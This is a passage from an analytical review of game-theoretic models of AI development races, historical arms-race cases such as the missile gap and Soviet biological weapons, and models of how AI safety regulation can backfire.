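The cancellation depends on strong assumptions. A state that holds back must expect its rival to deploy anyway, with the same chance of failure, and catastrophe must be equally bad for both states. If holding back gave a 20% chance that the rival would hold back too, the leader's advantage in the example would fall from 40 to 30. With that same chance and a D of 400, the advantage would disappear and the state would wait. Similarly, in the paper's contrast with nuclear weapons, a state that refrains from a nuclear first strike may well avoid the war, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason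 to refrain.

The paper justifies its assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, so rivals accelerate by default. It contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to start racing and restraint can be stable if failure would be bad enough. This defence is weaker than it looks, because rivals who are already racing can still notice a pause, as the companies in *Racing to Ruin* do.

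The incentive to race is stronger if each state believes it is more careful than its rival. Deploying first then gains an additional D(π_self − π_rival), which the paper calls the "saviour premium". A state in the example that gives itself a 50% chance of success and its rival 40% gains another 10 points from leading when D is 100, and 20 when D is 200. Here a warning does accelerate the race. It has the opposite effect on a state that considers its rival more careful, a case the paper does not discuss. If both states believe they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong.

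The paper concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making winners share the prize or making a developer post money that it would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system. In the example with a D of 100, the follower would need about 45% of the prize to bring deployment into line with the states' joint interest. The forfeit would have to be twice each state's loss from a catastrophe, which the paper concedes is more than anyone could post.

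### Pausing or racing at a 15% risk

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a state could serve its own interest through a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. In their model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

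A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe causes a loss of C. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, which has much the same role as enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a small lead in capability affects who wins. The main difference from the Armstrong model is that C can exceed 1, so states can regard catastrophe as much worse than defeat.

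For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give two thresholds for C, 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. In between, each state does what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. Lowering W to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would win.

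Unequal states behave differently. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, but raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. When C is above about 3.6, both states pause.

In this model, a belief that catastrophe would be worse therefore always favours pausing, but a belief that racing is more likely to cause a catastrophe has a mixed effect. If the risk for a racing state rises from 15% to 30%, the threshold for a mutual pause between evenly matched states falls from 1.6 to 0.6, which makes the pause easier to sustain. The threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to 21, which makes that much harder to justify, because the model assumes that a riskier race is also a faster one.

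Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes between 2023 and 2025 as signs that states see losing control of AI as increasingly harmful. This is the weakest part of their case, because in their model that harm is measured relative to the value of victory, and they offer no evidence that governments haven't also come to value victory more. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

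### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to separate the reasons developers race. In its model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main calibration, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule set that share at the same level for all three developers to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

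Under the common rule, a developer accepts another month's delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which compensates for receiving the rewards later. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again compensate for the later rewards, 0.5 arise because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and the remaining 7.5 compensate for falling behind in the contest for commercial leadership.

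The contest appears to be the main source of the extra catastrophe risk partly because the paper sets its strength so that developers spend half their computing power on research. The contest's estimated share also depends on the order in which factors are removed. Removing it first eliminates 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second eliminates 39%, for an average of 65%. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. The 75% comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper does not present it as a measurement.

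Developers who come to fear AI more may slow down or speed up, depending on what they have learned. If they learn that the hazard is 65% higher at every point, the paper's figures imply that they would cut research from 50% of computing power to about 11%, and the takeoff would last about 28 months. The chance of catastrophe would be roughly 71%, compared with 90% if they had not slowed down. If they instead learn that safety research is a quarter less productive than they thought, delay improves safety less, so they would raise research to 95%, the maximum. The chance of catastrophe would then be 89%, compared with 86% if they had kept the same speed.

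The paper also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and asks for internal controls, external audits and board oversight. It does not limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race, though it could make it safer. If the accord led every developer to raise safety work from 5% to 25% of computing power, developers would respond by raising research from 50% to 75%, which is a form of risk compensation, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%. The 25% is an assumption, since nobody knows how much safety work the accord will produce. With the same safety work and a common limit on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

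In these calculations, one developer slowing down alone still reduces the risk of catastrophe, though by less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who might respond differently.

More competitors make the race worse. Each developer spends 11% of its computing power on research when there are two developers, 50% when there are three, and the maximum of 95% when there are four. According to the summary of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed. Sharing discoveries has the opposite effect in the model. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead,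 and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers keep some work private and publish the rest late.

The table gives each model's prediction for what happens if all the players come to believe that AI is more dangerous.

| Model | Assumption that decides the answer | Predicted effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, basic version | Everyone sees a stop at once, and stopping ends the danger | Ends sooner |
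| Fudenberg and Koh, slow news or distrust | A company that stops must expect its rival to notice and follow | Stopping becomes easier, but a race to disaster remains possible |
| Fudenberg and Koh, lasting danger | The danger remains after everyone stops | Lasts longer if the existing hazard seems higher, but ends sooner if further progress seems to add more |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Companies can slow down and speed up again | Slows if the hazard is high enough |
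| *Strategic Preemption*, equally careful states | The rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of failure | No change |
| *Strategic Preemption*, each state trusts itself more | The rival's AI is more likely to fail | Speeds up |
| Roussel and colleagues | Catastrophe comes to seem worse relative to the value of winning | A pause becomes more likely |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, higher hazard throughout | Delay still buys enough safety knowledge | Slows |
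| *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, less productive safety research | Delay buys less safety knowledge | Speeds up |

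## The spiral model of arms races and its historical cases

The race models take each state's enmity or trust toward its rival as given and derive what the state will do. Political scientists and historians have studied where such views come from and how often they are mistaken. Much of their work starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. John Herz wrote about it under that name in 1950, and Robert Jervis developed it in a 1976 book on misperception and a 1978 article.

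### Why defensive steps look offensive

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but states seldom have such harmless means of protection. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also blockade other countries and seize their colonies. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, but that no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He overlooked the German trade and colonies that Britain could take in any quarrel.

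A state that knows its own aims are peaceful tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's objections as a sign of bad intentions. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. He said any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, Soviet alarm about the treaty could only be a sign of guilt.

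Such thinking can also lead people to overlook the option of restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared three possibilities for a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. It favoured building. Jervis noticed that it left out the possibility that neither country would build.

The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the *offence–defence balance*, meaning whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. Suppose a state spends an extra $100 million on forces that could attack its neighbour, and the neighbour can offset each dollar with 50 cents of defence. The neighbour spends $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and the additions shrink until the two have spent about $200 million between them. If offsetting each dollar costs $1.50 instead, the additions rise from $100 million to $150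 million to $225 million, and keep growing. The figures are invented to illustrate Jervis's reasoning.

Beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage can do as much damage as the advantage itself. In 1914 European leaders expected a short war that would reward whoever attacked first, so each side had a reason to attack. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

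The other condition is *distinguishability*, meaning whether a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If it can, a state can protect itself without frightening anyone, and its choice of weapons reveals something about its aims. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and offensive weapons can't be told apart from defensive ones.

### Opposite advice from two models

Jervis's work supports two accounts of how rivals end up at war. In the *spiral model*, rivals who want only security compete because they fear each other. In the *deterrence model*, restraint encourages an ambitious rival to press ahead, so strength is safer. According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, both models explain war through policies that leaders wrongly expect to make the other side comply. In the spiral model the mistaken policy is a threat, which frightens a rival into arming, and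 in the deterrence model it is a concession, which tempts a rival to demand more.

The remedy for one problem can therefore aggravate the other. Jervis cites British policy in the 1930s. Partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War, British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but it helped Hitler start a second war.

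The right remedy depends on whether a rival is a security seeker or an expansionist, but both will claim to be peaceful. Political scientists such as Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser have therefore studied *costly signals*, steps that a security seeker would take and an expansionist would refuse. Suppose a rival would gain 5 points from better relations if it withdrew the tanks it would need for an invasion. If it never meant to invade, it would lose only 2 points of protection, so it withdraws them. If it is planning an invasion, it would lose 10 points, so it keeps them. If the would-be invader stood to lose only 3 points, it would withdraw the tanks too, and the withdrawal would not show which kind of state it was.

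A signal of peaceful intent large enough to be convincing may leave a state exposed if its rival is not peaceful. Jervis suggests inspections, and dividing a large exchange into small ones so that neither side loses much if the other cheats.

A spiral can also arise without misunderstanding. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes distinguish conflicts fed by misperception from tragic ones caused by real competition for security. For example, two sides might understand each other perfectly, but if each needed the larger army to feel safe, no signal would help them.

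Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell whether the spiral model or the deterrence model fits an arms race, because greed and fear can produce identical behaviour. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, turned to historians' work in the Soviet and American archives. He concluded that Stalin would have been extremely difficult to reassure, because he saw rivals as mortal threats and needed foreign enemies to justify his power at home. After the mid-1960s, however, when both sides could retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither seems to have sought superiority for the sake of conquest, and Jervis thinks that more empathy could have limited the competition. Soviet leaders probably never planned an unprovoked invasion after 1950, but their army in Europe was larger than they needed and organised to attack. Western leaders had to assume the worst, and the United States added nuclear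 options in response. A defensive Soviet posture would have given the West the costly signal it lacked. The deterrence model therefore seems to fit the start of the Cold War better, and the spiral model fits part of the later arms race.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit with a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. The US Air Force forecast that the Soviets would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy, according to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site summarising an article in Foreign Policy. The forecast was based on how many missiles Soviet factories could build, not how many they were building. In 1961 the Soviets had 4, against 40 American missiles, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

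The United States hurried its missile programme in 1957 out of a sincere but greatly exaggerated fear of Soviet missiles, and this early haste fits the spiral model well. Khrushchev made the fear worse by boasting about his missile factories. He was acting on the deterrence model, in which a weak state should look strong, but he helped provoke an American build-up that left the Soviet Union much further behind.

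The spiral model does not explain why the United States kept building missiles after it learned the truth, until it had more than 1,000. Jervis lists domestic explanations for this kind of behaviour, such as the political influence of the armed forces, and the Air Force stood to receive the new missiles.

The Soviet reaction is also ambiguous. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he feared an American first strike. Some historians have concluded from Soviet records that he also wanted to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which sounds aggressive. But Jervis finds that Khrushchev's concern with Berlin was itself mainly defensive, because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Whether the episode counts as a spiral depends on how far back a historian traces the motives.

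### The Manhattan Project after the German programme had stalled

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and many of the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb were refugees who feared Hitler would get one first. In 1942 the German army concluded that it could not have a bomb in time to affect the war. Germany continued a small research effort, which never produced a working reactor.

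The Americans did not know this when they expanded their project the same year. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project only because of the German threat, resigned, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested a bomb in July, and in August they dropped two on Japan.

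Racing to build an atomic bomb was a defensible choice in 1942, because Nazi Germany was expansionist and American leaders could not have inspected its laboratories. The deterrence model is a reasonable guide for a government in that position, even if the rival later turns out to have given up. What happened after 1944 is more troubling. By then the United States was at war with Japan, suspicious of the Soviet Union and committed to an enormous investment, so the project no longer depended on the fear that had started it. Evidence that a rival has given up may not stop a race if it arrives late.

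Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, later recalled deciding that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk igniting the atmosphere. In the terms of the race models, he considered catastrophe far more harmful than losing. The test went ahead because calculations suggested that ignition was practically impossible, so the government never had to choose between those two harms.

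### Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 convention

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Three years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The United States believed that both sides were giving up these weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit that the anthrax came from the plant until 1992.

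Of the three cases, this one best supports the deterrence model. The United States gave up a class of weapons, its rival took advantage, and Western governments lacked clear proof for well over a decade. Anyone proposing an AI treaty without inspections has to explain why it would go better.

But it's weaker evidence that restraint caused the Soviet build-up, or that competing would have been safer. The Soviet programme was decades old by 1972, and its directors might have expanded it whatever the Americans did. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were working in secret. If so, the Soviets cheated partly out of the fear that the spiral model describes, and American restraint failed partly because nobody could verify it. A continued American programme would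 also have added a second source of leaks like the one in Sverdlovsk.

The United States could tolerate being cheated because it had nuclear weapons. Jervis argues that states cooperate most easily when they lose little if the other side defects, and that fear of large losses is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, a state that held back while its rival cheated could lose everything.

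### Applying the models to superintelligence

Supporters of seeking a large lead worry that a rival might break an agreement to stop, as the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and let its holders dominate everyone else. On this view, an early lead protects against an authoritarian rival building superintelligence first. Ben Buchanan argues that a lead could also give developers more time for safety work. Supporters add that researchers learn most about controlling powerful AI by studying it, so a slower race would also slow safety research.

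Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and argue that it counts against racing. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, then China or Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. If they did not understand what was at stake, they would have no such reason, but the United States would also have no race to win. A project of that size would be difficult to hide. Its rivals might also refrain from attacking because they expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety. Katzke and Futerman also argue that only a very sudden jump in ability would give a decisive advantage, and that people are most likely to lose control of the system during such a jump.

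Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that a large lead may be impossible to keep. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as able as the best humans in every field of thought.) They put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, too low to stop a determined state from stealing a model. They also argue that safety research loses much of its value in a race, because discovering that a system is dangerous does little good if competitive pressure keeps developers from stopping work on it.

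Both papers model the disagreement as a game between two states. The figures below are one state's payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their figures is meaningful, and the same applies to the other figures.

| Outcome for one state | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the racers' view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: their revision | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
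| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the racers' view, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, which makes the game a *prisoner's dilemma*. Katzke and Futerman describe a *trust dilemma*, in which each state wants to hold back if the other will. On their figures, if a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, so even imperfect inspections might give a state enough confidence to hold back.

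The revised figures of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support a weaker conclusion than their paper draws. They say that racing is no longer the dominant choice. On their figures, racing now does only as well as restraint against a rival who holds back, but it still does better against a rival who races. A state with any doubt about its rival should therefore race, unless its own choice affects what the rival does. They argue that it does, because racing persuades rivals that they must race too. If racing leads the rival to race with a 60% chance, restraint is the better choice only if it lowers that chance below 40%. They also argue that cooperation has benefits of its own, which would improve the first row and make restraint easier to justify. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

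Katzke and Futerman's result depends on a different assumption, shared by the spiral model, that states want security above all else. If one state valued sole possession of superintelligence at 12 instead of 2, it would race even against a rival it trusted completely. A state that wants only security may also race. In their example, such a state sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% risk that its rival will build it otherwise, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. Inspections that reduced the 20% to 5% would reverse its decision. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can verify restraint. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need huge, visible data centres, but they concede that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make such a project harder to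 detect.

A third proposal, by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses deterrence to prevent a race. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time, but they worry that if projects became hard to sabotage with cyberattacks, states could only threaten missile strikes.

### Limits of the nuclear comparison

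*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that a nuclear weapon is one kind of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and harder to detect, private companies do much of the work, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Because AI is general-purpose, scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, though they accept that it could include one in military AI.

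The missiles in the missile gap mostly threatened the other side. Building more of them cost money and raised the danger of war, but a missile factory could not by itself destroy both countries. In the race models of AI, however, the danger comes from building the technology itself. Of the three historical cases, only the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological programme involved a similar danger, and on very different scales.

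Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which policies would fail. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One study she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. If an AI slowdown kept one country ahead, rivals could see it the same way. According to the same study, the treaty that later limited the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Another study finds that Soviet spies obtained the key ideas of the Manhattan Project despite strict secrecy, which suggests that a lead in AI research would leak away too.

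### What case histories cannot show

Historians study the missile gap because the estimate was wrong, and the Biological Weapons Convention because the Soviet Union cheated. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) warned that wars have too many causes, and misperceptions too many effects, for any definitive conclusion about how one influences the other. According to an adambrown.info summary of the article, scholars prefer to study wars, so they know little about how accurately states see each other in peacetime.

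If historians examined 50 arms races and found exaggerated fear behind 40 of them, they could not conclude that exaggerated fear usually leads to an arms race. There might have been 400 other exaggerated fears that did not lead to one and that no historian wrote about. The deterrence model has the same problem. An ambitious government that held back because its rival looked strong leaves little to study, as does a government that never started a weapons programme because it trusted a treaty. Case histories can show how both kinds of mistake happen, but not which is more common.

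## Models of rules that make things worse

A safety rule can raise total risk, even if every company it covers obeys it, if work moves to less careful developers or companies rush to beat the deadline. Simple arithmetic shows how much of either it takes for a rule to backfire.

### Work that moves elsewhere

Suppose a government bans a kind of AI work whose hazard is h, meaning that each unit of it has a chance h of causing a catastrophe. Most of the work stops, but a share L moves to developers whose hazard is k. The danger that remains is L × k for each unit banned, so the ban backfires when

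L > h/k.

If the new developers are three times as dangerous as the old ones, the ban backfires when more than a third of the work moves. If they are 1.5 times as dangerous, it backfires when more than two-thirds moves. If they are no more dangerous than the old ones, the ban cannot backfire, though it may not reduce risk either.

Most AI laws try to make work safer instead of stopping it. If a rule cuts the hazard of the work that stays from h to g, the danger per unit becomes Lk + (1 − L)g, and the rule backfires when

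L > (h − g)/(k − g).

With h at 1%, g at 0.5% and k at 3%, the break-even share is a fifth instead of a third, because a milder rule prevents less harm, so less leakage is enough to cancel its benefit. But a milder rule also gives people less reason to leave, so it isn't necessarily more likely to backfire.

Only work that moves because of the rule counts towards L. For example, the users Z.ai won from other Chinese suppliers after the order against Fable 5 were not leakage.

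The value of k is harder to estimate. Accident risk depends on what a system can do as well as on how well its developer has tested it, so a company six months behind the leaders may have a lower hazard than they do despite worse precautions. Missing safeguards matter more when the danger is misuse, and misuse also shifts more easily to other developers' systems. A user can switch to another model in minutes, whereas another developer may not have the chips to take over a large training run. A leakage backfire is therefore more plausible for restrictions on using AI than for restrictions on training it.

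### Work that hurries to beat the date

Suppose developers plan A units of work, and from a certain date a rule will cut the hazard of each unit from h to g. The developers rush m units to finish before that date, at a hazard of r. Without the rule, the total danger would be Ah. With it, the total is mr + (A − m)g, so the rule backfires when

m(r − h) > (A − m)(h − g).

The left side is the hazard that rushing adds, and the right side is the hazard that the rule removes from work that isn't rushed. With 10 units of work, a normal hazard of 1%, a regulated hazard of 0.5% and a rushed hazard of 1.5%, the total is 10 percentage points without the rule and 5 with it if nobody rushes. Each rushed unit adds one point, so the rule increases the total hazard if developers rush more than five units.

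If developers bring work forward without hurrying it, the rule still helps, but less. In that case r equals h, so the left side is zero. Moving three units forward leaves a total of 6.5 points, which is worse than 5 but better than 10. In AI, though, work done earlier may be riskier even if it isn't hurried, because safety researchers have had less time, and r has to include that added risk. A deadline could also prompt work that nobody would otherwise have done. Six extra units at the normal hazard would raise the total to 11 points, even if none of the work were hurried.

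Dividing by A shows that the rule backfires when m/A exceeds (h − g)/(r − g), which is the leakage formula with r in place of k. The table gives the break-even shares for rules of different strength when the normal hazard is 1%.

| Hazard under the rule | Share that must rush, at a hazard of 1.5% | Share that must move, at a hazard of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.75% | 33% | 11% |
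| 0.9% | 17% | 5% |

The two effects can also combine. Suppose a rule cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.5%, but 20% of the work rushes ahead of the rule and 15% moves to less careful developers. Neither share is large enough to make the rule backfire on its own, but together they raise the average hazard to about 1.08%. Nobody knows these shares for AI, though economists have measured leakage and early action in other industries.

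### The green paradox

The classic model of reactions to an announced policy is the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn's *green paradox*. He argued in 2008 that a climate policy could speed up global warming if the owners of oil, coal and gas expected it to become stricter.

The argument depends on when an owner prefers to sell. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $60 this year, the owner expects a price of $63 next year, and the interest rate is 5%. Ignoring the cost of extraction, the owner does equally well by waiting or by selling now and investing the money. If the government announces a $10 tax starting next year, waiting will bring in only $53, worth about $50.50 today, so the owner sells now. As other owners do the same, this year's price falls until owners no longer gain by selling early. At the lower price, the world burns more oil this year than it would have without the tax.

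A tax doesn't always have this effect. If the $10 tax applies in both years, the owner gets $50 now or the equivalent of $50.50 by waiting, so the owner waits. The paradox requires a tax that rises faster than the interest rate and oil that its owners would eventually sell whatever the tax. If the tax makes expensive deposits not worth extracting, total emissions may fall even though this year's rise. Economists therefore distinguish a *weak* green paradox, in which emissions rise at first, from a *strong* one, which alone counts as a backfire because total climate damage rises.

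AI resembles oil in that a developer with a nearly finished model may well launch it a month early to avoid a costly duty that is about to take effect. The comparison is otherwise loose, because an owner who sells oil this year has less to sell next year, while a company that finishes a model in December can start another in January. Hurrying may therefore add to the total amount of AI work.

AI developers probably also have less room to speed up than oil owners. Competition already gives them reason to use all their computing power, so a company that wants to finish sooner may have to delay another project or skip some testing. That suggests a small m and a high r. Companies also have to invest in data centres years ahead, so a rule that lowers the expected profit from them could slow development before the rule takes effect.

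### A minimum standard that lets the supplier do less

A rule can also backfire among companies that remain subject to it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a general-purpose AI provider and a specialist company that adapts the provider's model, for example to summarise doctors' notes. The paper has since appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences.

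The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the provider, the specialist or both. The provider then builds the model, and the specialist improves it and sells the product. The companies share the revenue, which grows with the product's safety because customers value safety. If either company withdraws, both get nothing.

In an earlier version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues consider a case in which safety is the only quality that matters. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

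Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.4, which is lower than the companies already achieve. The provider knows the specialist must reach 0.4 to sell anything, so it adds no safety. It receives half of 0.4, or 0.20, and spends nothing, so its profit is higher than before. The specialist has to add all 0.4 itself, at a cost of 0.16, and is left with 0.04. The product is less safe than it was before the requirement, even though both companies comply with the law.

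The table compares this rule with stricter ones, using the formulas from the same version of the paper.

| Rule | Safety added by provider | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

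In this example, a rule for the specialist backfires if the minimum it sets is between 0.375 and 0.5. With a minimum just above 0.375, safety falls by a quarter. Below 0.375, the provider earns more by carrying on as before, and above 0.5 the rule forces the product to be safer than it was.

The strict rule for both companies doubles safety and leaves both better off. Each would like to invest more if the other did the same, but without a rule to make the deal binding, the specialist would break it once the provider had paid its share. The provider does best, however, when a strict rule applies only to the specialist, so a large AI company that lobbies for rules on applications instead of models may be trying to shift the cost of safety to other companies.

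The effect also occurs with other numbers. In the later version, where companies also invest in performance, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for specialists backfires if costs are quadratic, as in the example, and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. In simulations, the effect still occurs when the companies can renegotiate how they share revenue. A rule that applies only to the provider never backfires in the model.

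In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), Laufer calls a minimum "weak" only if it is at or below the level companies would have reached anyway, and says the model does not measure any existing law. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026), Dickens uses the word for light-touch laws that might pass while a strong international ban on superintelligence is out of reach. Such a law could still require more than companies would do anyway, in which case it would not be weak in Laufer's sense.

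How well the model fits AI depends on whether a specialist can make up for safety work that the provider leaves out. Laufer's article gives a reason to doubt that it can, since a medical software company cannot easily find the vulnerabilities in a model that someone else trained. If the regulator's tests would reveal those vulnerabilities, the provider has to fix them or lose the sale, and the rule no longer backfires. But a product whose vulnerabilities the tests miss could be less safe than the minimum implies.

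The model also has only one provider, whereas a real specialist could switch to a rival with a safer product. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois place their duties on the developers of the largest AI models, which is the safer choice in this model. The worry applies more to rules about particular uses of AI, especially those that write existing practice into law.

### When enforced caution costs the racers more than it saves

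A rule may reduce danger and still make people worse off. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers who either follow safety procedures or ignore them and work faster. A developer who ignores them may lose all its gains in a setback. Developers imitate whoever is doing best, so profitable strategies spread.

In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way. If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, then each developer earns, on average, 1.5(1 − p) times as much per unit of time when everyone is unsafe as when everyone is safe, where p is the chance of a setback. So if p is below a third, they are all better off when everyone is unsafe.

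Individual developers will take much larger risks. If the prize per unit of time is 1, a safe developer gets 0.5 against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets 1.5 against a safe rival and 0.75 against an unsafe one, both multiplied by 1 − p. If safe and unsafe rivals are equally common, an unsafe developer does better on average unless the risk p is above about 78%.

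Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Developers are careful without regulation when the risk is higher, and enforced caution makes them worse off when it is lower. At a 20% risk, for example, unsafe developers earn on average 1.2 times as much as safe ones would. With more than two developers, regulation helps over a wider range of risks, because one of them is more likely to be reckless and win. In a long race, where regular income matters more than the prize, developers may even be more careful than is good for them.

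This is a real drawback of regulation, but it doesn't raise the risk of catastrophe. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, and in their main model a setback harms only the developer that took the risk. Their conclusions for the short race still hold when developers share the damage, but a catastrophe would also harm everyone outside the race. If the harm to outsiders from each disaster were 100 times what a developer would earn in a safe race, regulation would lower total welfare only if the risk were below 0.5/(1.5 + 100), or about 0.5%, instead of 33%. The case against regulating a short race is therefore plausible for ordinary product failures but very weak for catastrophes.

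The race model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn implies that restricting developers' computing power does not always help, according to UChicago Harris (2026). When there are few developers, giving them more resources may improve safety, because they can then work on safety as well as speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The model's result matters for AI if companies with less computing power would cut safety work before research on new capabilities.

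### Rules precise enough to game

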